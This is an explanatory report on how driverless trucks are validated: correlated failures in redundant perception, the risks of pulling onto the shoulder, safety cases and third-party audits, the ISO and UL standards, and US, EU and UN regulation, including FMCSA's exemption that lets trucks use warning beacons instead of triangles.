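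Experiments with small networks found much more overlap. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained networks to classify simple images such as handwritten characters. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 0.60, even when their designs and training data differed. For rare failures, this is nearly the same as a shared fraction of 60%, the last row of the table. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as different sensors might, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to gain the full benefit of independence. These results do not transfer numerically to trucks, but they show that developers can't assume independence.

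Measuring independence takes a lot of data as well. To show that no more than 1% of one channel's failures coincide with the other's, a developer needs to observe about 300 failures of the first channel without the second failing at the same time. At one failure per 10,000 encounters, that takes three million encounters. Testing the two channels together for a joint failure rate of one in a million takes as many. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers have another reason to believe the channels fail independently, or can produce relevant failures deliberately.

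Cameras, radar and lidar have different physical weaknesses. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that some faults corrupt the sensor data before the software combines it. In a truck travelling at 65 mph, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts a stationary object almost six metres from its true relative position. Calibration errors can also shift an object's measured position while every sensor appears healthy. At 450 metres, an error of half a degree shifts it sideways by 3.9 metres, more than the width of a lane.

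The networks can also share errors through their training. If nobody collected examples of an unusual trailer, every network may fail to recognise it. Bagnell says Aurora uses an offline version of its driving system to suggest labels, which human experts then check. This probably improves most labels, but if both the offline system and the experts missed a kind of object, networks for several sensors could learn the same mistake.

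Redundancy is more convincing for hardware. Aurora says its trucks have redundant steering, braking, power and computing, and that the backups are very unlikely to fail together for the same reason. Engineers can test much of this by disconnecting one part and checking that the other takes over. Waabi is waiting for Volvo to finish validating Volvo's truck, and in Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), Urtasun said the driverless launch would be in the first quarter of 2027. Waabi's chief operating officer, Lior Ron, says in FreightWaves' *Beyond the highway* that the driver can safely leave only when the manufacturer has a fully redundant truck ready. Such a truck protects against a failed computer, but two working computers that run the same network will make the same mistake.

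### Why stopping is not harmless

Aurora's Fault Management System continuously checks the truck's hardware and software and links each fault to a planned response. If a sensor is dirty, the truck cleans it with air and washer fluid, and pulls over if that isn't enough. After a tyre blowout, the truck checks its remaining systems and pulls over when it can do so safely. Pulling over in these cases is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, and is meant to bring the truck to a minimal risk condition.

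The shoulder is only a relatively safe place. A 2.6-metre-wide trailer on a three-metre shoulder has at most 40 centimetres to spare, and other trucks pass at highway speed. A bridge or work zone may have no shoulder at all. Aurora's trucks flash amber lights to warn approaching traffic, but a drowsy driver may still hit the trailer. A fleet of 200 trucks that drove a total of 45 million miles a year and stopped on the shoulder once every 20,000 miles would make about six such stops a day.

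Getting back into traffic is risky too. A loaded truck accelerating at 0.3 m/s² would need 97 seconds and 1.4 kilometres to reach 65 mph.

Aurora therefore prefers to continue to selected places on frontage roads just off the highway, if the truck can still reach them. This means driving for longer with a fault. Suppose the main brake controller has failed and the backup fails once per 10,000 hours. Over three miles at 65 mph, the chance of losing the backup is about 1 in 200,000. If the trip had four hours left, the chance over that time would be 1 in 2,500, so driving to a nearby frontage road is reasonable but finishing the trip may not be.

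Remote specialists can help with decisions that allow time for thought, such as how to get past an unusual road closure. They see the truck's sensor data and can suggest what to do, but they can't drive the truck, and it acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. After a stop, a specialist can clear the truck to continue. Specialists aren't a fallback for sudden hazards, because a truck at 65 mph would travel 290 metres in the ten seconds a specialist might need to understand the scene.

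### When perception misses the object

A network that mistakes a trailer for open road can still pass every health check because no component has failed, so nothing prompts the truck to request help. Invariants and monitors don't catch the error either if they rely on the same network's list of objects.

A second channel helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first. The illustrative budget used earlier allowed a truck to miss one in 31,600 stationary vehicles. If two channels each missed one in 1,000, they would meet that budget only if no more than about 3% of their failures shared a cause. If 60% did, the two together would miss one vehicle in 1,700.

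A monitor could also work from raw lidar data and allow full speed only while the measurements show a clear road for the whole stopping distance. It would only need to detect that something is in the way, not recognise it as a trailer, so a landscape photograph on the trailer's doors should not fool it. It would be much worse at detecting low debris, which can lie between neighbouring laser beams. If it treated every gap in the data as an obstacle, the truck would brake constantly, so engineers would again have to balance missed objects against false alarms.

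Developers can test how much protection such a design gives by placing a soft dummy trailer in the lane on a closed track, deleting the trailer from the main network's output and seeing whether the truck still stops. If it doesn't, the other safeguards depend on the network they are supposed to check.

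## Safety cases, audits and permission to operate

A safety case connects individual track results with evidence from simulation, proofs and road miles. One such result might be that, in one test on one track, a truck stopped for a dummy trailer that engineers had deleted from its main network's output. The safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the truck is acceptably safe between Dallas and Houston", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test or inspect.

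### One claim taken apart

A safety case might claim that the truck avoids stationary objects in its lane at 65 mph. That claim is false as written, because no truck can avoid a crate that lands 50 metres ahead when the next lane is full. Engineers first have to state which objects and conditions it covers, and how often the truck may fail. For stationary vehicles, they could use the earlier illustrative limit of one failure in about 31,600 encounters. The table shows one way to divide the claim for a wet road.

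| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises the object at least 213 metres away | Replayed recordings, track tests with dummy vehicles | Kinds of object missing from the data |
| The planner brakes or changes lanes without causing another crash | Closed-loop simulation, a proved stopping-distance rule | Real drivers may react differently from simulated ones |
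| The truck slows at 2.3 m/s² or more | Brake tests with different loads and trailers | Worn brakes, or less grip than expected |
| The truck slows down when it cannot see far enough | Tests in rain and fog, checks on sensor range | Spray may shorten the range without the software noticing |
| A back-up channel stops the truck if the main network misses the object | Track tests with the object deleted from the network's output | Both channels may fail for the same reason |

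These sub-claims depend on each other. The 213-metre figure is correct only if the truck slows at 2.3 m/s². If worn brakes managed only 2 m/s², the truck would need 240 metres to stop, and even perfect evidence of recognition at 213 metres would not be enough. The perception and brake teams might each pass their own tests without noticing this dependence, so the safety case has to record the deceleration they both assume.

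Doubts also add up. If engineers are 95% sure of each of the first four sub-claims, and all four have to be true, the chance that they all are could be as low as 80%. The back-up channel can make up for some of this doubt, but only where the main network is at fault.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason why an argument might be wrong. An unusual trailer that nobody has tested is a defeater for the claim about recognition. The developer can collect data on such trailers, lower the truck's speed or accept the risk, but the safety case should record which it chose and why.

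Critics of safety cases worry that people who have to support a claim will look for evidence in its favour, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. One of these aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A truck developer can reduce this risk by having a separate team try to disprove each claim.

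### What the standards ask for

Four standards matter most for a truck that relies on deep learning.

ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. It requires stricter design and testing for hazards that are more severe, more frequent or harder to avoid. Its numerical limits apply to random hardware failures, which at the strictest level should occur less than about once in 100 million hours. The limits don't cover a network mistaking a trailer for open road, because that isn't a hardware failure.

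ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, does cover that mistake. The developer has to look for such hazards, reduce them, and justify the remaining risk against validation targets it sets itself.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers should write safety requirements for the trained component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, analyse how the component could fail and keep monitoring it in use. To support the recognition claim, a developer would have to explain why its data contain enough kinds of trailer, at enough distances and in enough kinds of weather.

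UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. It lists topics the case must address, from perception to maintenance, along with mistakes to avoid. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show whether the claims still hold on the road. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark.

None of the four standards sets an error rate at which a trained network counts as safe. That is reasonable, because the acceptable rate depends on the truck's speed, its other safeguards and how often it meets each hazard. But it means two developers could both follow the standards and have very different crash rates.

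### Aurora's safety case

Aurora's top-level claim is that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) divides this claim into five principles. The vehicle must be proficient (it drives well), fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient to misuse and attack. The company must keep improving it and earn the trust of the public and regulators.

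Each principle divides into claims narrow enough for employees to support with evidence. Aurora distinguishes product evidence, such as test results, from process evidence, such as an internal audit showing that a team followed the agreed procedure. A track test of the recognition claim would need both, because a good result means little if the team repeated the test until the truck passed.

Aurora uses the framework as a template to build a separate safety case for each kind of vehicle, operating domain and type of operation. According to Aurora (2022), the case for public roads had about 200 claims with an operator at the wheel, almost 500 without one, and about 550 when a customer owned and operated the driverless vehicles.

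A safety case this large can contain a false claim even if each claim meets a high standard. If each of 500 claims had a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 39% chance that at least one was false. Many false claims, such as one about a training record, would be harmless. The number of claims is therefore a poor measure of the argument's strength, which depends on the few claims that could lead to a death if they were false.

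Aurora assigns a team to gather evidence for each claim, then assesses whether that evidence is sufficient. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives decides whether to approve, restrict or postpone the operation. These people know the system well and can stop a launch, but they work for a company that benefits from launching on time, which is a good reason to bring in outside reviewers.

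### What the outside reviewers checked

In June 2026, the safety-engineering firm Edge Case announced that it had audited Aurora's safety case over three months. Its reviewers examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of its claims, which they chose themselves. They compared Aurora's work with NHTSA guidance and with standards and industry practices including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. Edge Case concluded that the case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

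The third-party audit is useful evidence that Aurora has a coherent safety case and keeps it up to date. It is also more thorough than a review of one test or component. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, a trade-press report, repeats the companies' description of the audit as one of the first independent evaluations of an entire safety case.

The announcement goes further than the audit when it says Edge Case confirmed that Aurora's safety claims "are backed by hard facts". Reviewers who check a sample can confirm only the claims in it. If they picked 50 of 500 claims at random and only one of the 500 were badly supported, they would have a 90% chance of missing it. Even if 27 were badly supported, they would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. Reviewers who deliberately chose the most dangerous claims would do better, but Edge Case does not say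 how many claims it checked or which ones.

The announcement also doesn't include or link to the full report, so readers can't see what problems the reviewers found or whether they examined the evidence about the neural networks. It doesn't name ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800, although its list of standards ends with "and more". It gives no crash rate or driving test results. An audit of this kind is a poor basis for the announcement's reference to the system's "readiness for America's highways".

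Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. Companies routinely pay their own auditors, so the payment alone is not a reason to dismiss the result, but the board seat is a closer tie. Publishing the full report would help answer the concern because other engineers could judge the work.

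According to Waymo, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's processes for managing its safety case and its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors read policies, interviewed employees and observed the remote operation for several days. They found that the safety-case process followed ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases, and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

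TÜV SÜD checked whether Waymo has a sound way of writing and assessing claims, while Edge Case also examined some of the claims. Edge Case's audit therefore came closer to assessing whether a truck is safe. However, Waymo has published a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers, which is stronger evidence than either audit.

Torc describes its approach but publishes few results. It compares its simulations with road driving by measuring hard braking, hard swerves and time to collision. It also works with Stanford University to find gaps in its data, which is a practical way to look for distribution shift. For example, if the simulated training data contained many pickups carrying planks and the road data contained none, engineers would know to collect road examples.

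Torc also says industry self-assessment isn't enough and names Edge Case and Stanford among its outside partners. It claims to have already overcome the technical challenge but gives no test results that would let outsiders check this. Of the three developers, Torc offers the least public evidence for its conclusion.

### Keeping the evidence valid

An audit assesses the safety case at one moment, but the truck keeps changing. After each change, the developer has to work out which evidence still applies.

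After a change to the truck, a review of the safety case can start with an impact analysis, which identifies the claims that depend on what changed. A new lidar affects claims about detection range, sensor alignment and processing delay, as well as every network that uses lidar data. It does not affect brake tests on the same chassis. Engineers can often trace such connections through the code of conventional software, but they can't do this for a retrained network, so they have to treat every claim about the network as open until new tests support it.

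Regression tests show whether a new version has lost an ability the old one had. Engineers run both versions on the same scenarios, some of which should be kept out of training, and compare the results case by case because a lower failure total can still include new failures. If the old version fails 100 of 100,000 scenarios and the new one fails 50, the new version may have fixed 80 failures and introduced 30. If those 30 all involve people on the shoulder, the developer should not release the new version.

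In a staged release, a few trucks use the new version before the rest of the fleet. Suppose the old version brakes hard once every 5,000 miles and the new one does so twice as often. Ten trucks, each driving 225,000 miles a year, would cover about 86,000 miles in two weeks. Engineers would expect about 17 hard brakings from the old version and would see about 35, a noticeable increase. They would learn almost nothing about fatal crashes in that time, so the developer has to decide in advance which more frequent events should stop the release.

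Field indicators continue this check after the release and work best when each one is tied to a claim. For example, if the safety case assumes that the truck recognises stopped vehicles at 213 metres, the trucks can record how far away they first recognised each one. A run of shorter distances would show, before any crash, that the claim is failing. Aurora says it calculates such indicators from fleet data to spot trends and unexpected behaviour. However, a truck records no distance for an object it never recognises, so engineers would need another source, such as a later search of the raw lidar data, to find those cases.

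A new route needs an impact analysis too, even if the truck stays the same. When a developer extends a service from Texas to Phoenix, the evidence about visibility may no longer apply, though most of the evidence about brakes does.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

No federal agency has to approve a truck's learned driving policy before the truck goes on the road. Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* (November 2026) reports that federal regulators still have not set clear, nationwide safety rules for autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own trucks meet federal vehicle standards, such as those for brakes, and NHTSA can act later if it finds a defect.

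NHTSA also encourages developers to submit safety self-assessments. These are voluntary, and the agency neither approves nor comments on them, according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Developers mostly submit general descriptions of their products.

A US rule on how autonomous vehicles behave on the road could create a driving test, though current plans do not. In July, the administration was working on requirements for this behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Guthrie (2026) reported in *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built* that the Department of Transportation announced a new strategy for automated vehicles in September.

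Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that NHTSA wants to drop the requirement for manual controls, such as turn-signal levers, in vehicles that only an ADS can drive. The agency also wants to standardise optional cyan lamps that show when an ADS is driving. One commenter warned that people who see the lamps may cut in or brake sharply because they expect the vehicle to give way. If so, developers would have to update their simulated traffic to reflect this behaviour.

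In Congress, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in the House in 2025, would create a national framework for driverless trucks and limit conflicting state rules. The Connected Vehicle Security Act deals with components from foreign adversaries. The House was due to consider it in December 2026, according to Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA's support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department examine the security risks of Chinese lidar, but not how safely a truck drives.

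Texas, where Aurora began its driverless service, passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025, which requires companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before they run driverless vehicles commercially. A company must state, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails and record data. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public, but the law relies mainly on the company's own statements.

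California requires much more. Until April 2026, it did not allow autonomous vehicles above 10,000 pounds on its roads. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer of heavy trucks must now complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply for a commercial deployment permit. Covington adds that at least 200,000 of the million miles must be in California.

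A million miles of driving is a serious test of everyday competence but weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. Even if all the miles were driverless and free of fatal crashes, they would show with 95% confidence only that the fatal crash rate was below about 190 times the human benchmark. The mileage rule can keep out an immature system, but most of the evidence that a system is safe must come from the safety case.

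The developer must submit that safety case, covering at least 14 areas, and the department can bring in outside experts to evaluate it. Before granting a deployment permit, the department must find that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules do not define this term. This gives the department a lot of discretion, and its decisions will depend heavily on whether its reviewers can judge evidence about neural networks.

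Some changes need a modified permit, which requires additional miles and documents. Covington's examples range from a different level of automation to different days of operation. This rule keeps the evidence closer to the actual service, but it can delay improvements.

California also collects data that the federal crash reports lack. Developers have to report miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, so the state can calculate rates per mile. When safety requires it, the state can limit a fleet's size and speed, and where and in what weather it operates. These powers suit a technology whose risks only become clear in use, because the state can restrict a fleet without banning it.

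In August, Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies permitted to test heavy trucks in California. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, have sued the department over the new rules. If the union wins, developers could lose both access to California's roads and the strictest permit process in the country.

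### Europe and the United Nations

European authorities approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. The EU's rules for automated driving systems, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, date from 2022. They require the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. At 65 mph, that is one per 650 million miles, about ten times stricter than the current American rate of one death per 62 million large-truck miles. To demonstrate that rate through road driving alone, a fleet would need to drive nearly two billion miles without a death. The limit is a target for the whole system and includes no method for showing that the system's neural network meets it. Member states also help decide where driverless vehicles may operate.

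On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules cover goods vehicles, including heavy trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a tracker of UN documents. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and continuous monitoring after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

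Japan's representative explained in March that the forum's drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with strict pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that there is no single performance number. This approach makes sense for systems that meet too many situations to list, but approval will depend on how demanding each authority is. Guidance on what evidence to accept was still a draft in mid-2026, and a separate UN reference document on artificial intelligence in vehicles is due only in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

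The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, the basis for UN Regulation No. 185, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for a matching regulation under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. The American vote therefore doesn't give any truck permission to operate in Texas or oblige Texas to change its law.

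Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News said it would take roughly one month, while CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the working party that drafted them told AFP to expect January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, since new regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take at least six months to enter into force. On that timetable, it was not yet in force in late 2026. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but warned against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

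### The warning-beacon exemption

In October 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gave driverless trucks a five-year exemption that is important to the industry. The exemption concerns what a truck does after it has stopped and does not certify that the truck can drive safely.

Federal rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to put out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, within ten minutes. One goes about 10 feet from the truck and the others about 100 feet ahead and behind. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so the exemption lets trucks with a Level 4 system use flashing beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025) granted an earlier temporary waiver from three rules, all of which concern warning devices or lamps.

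FMCSA had refused a similar request from Aurora and Waymo in December 2024 because the request lacked "necessary monitoring controls". Aurora sued, then dropped the case after it received the waiver in 2025. The new exemption also applies to other companies. According to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026), the exemption requires the beacons to be on within five minutes, and companies must report crashes within five days and file annual reports.

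Aurora argues that beacons are likely to be at least as safe as triangles and that using them spares people from walking along a busy highway to set up triangles. It has little evidence from actual use. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?* reports that between October 2025 and January 2026, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used the beacons for nearly ten hours without a reported crash. The miles are almost irrelevant, because the beacons only matter while the truck is stopped. Ten hours without a crash show with 95% confidence only that crashes happen less than once every 3.3 hours of use on average, and a rate close to that limit would be terrible.

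The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) says Aurora's research doesn't cover the full range of curves, hills, weather, trailers and equipment failures. It adds that the beacons may not work if the truck is on its side or has lost power. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* quotes FMCSA's reply that triangles can also fall over, and that drivers may place them badly or not at all. The agency said it had "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often.

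That reply is partly fair, but a lack of data is not evidence that the two are equally safe. Hills and bends are OOIDA's best examples. Where something blocks the view, drivers have to place a warning device up to 500 feet from the truck, so someone approaching at 65 mph can pass it about five seconds before reaching the truck. A beacon on the cab can't warn drivers who can't yet see the truck. On a straight road at night, a bright light that comes on immediately may well be better than a triangle that appears ten minutes later. Aurora could settle much of this with trials that measure when approaching drivers slow down or change lanes on different kinds of road.

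The Truck Safety Coalition, which campaigns for stricter truck safety rules, objected more broadly. It called the exemption "regulatory malpractice" and said, according to Land Line, that no technology this revolutionary had ever received such a "hall pass" with so little information. This overstates the exemption, because FMCSA did not waive the rules on brakes or unsafe driving. But the coalition is right about the practical effect. The triangle rule was one of the few federal rules a driverless truck could not obey, and Aurora says the decision "cleared the way for driverless freight at scale". FMCSA removed that obstacle without any federal review of whether the trucks' software can recognise a stopped vehicle in time.

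The courts have not examined that question either. Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van, challenged the earlier waivers in September, arguing that trucks without warning triangles put him at risk. FMCSA called the danger speculative, and on 5 October the appeals court refused to suspend the waivers while it considered the case. That same day, Giannoulias asked the court to reconsider, citing internal documents that he said came from a current Aurora employee. Two days later, Aurora asked the court to seal the documents as proprietary.
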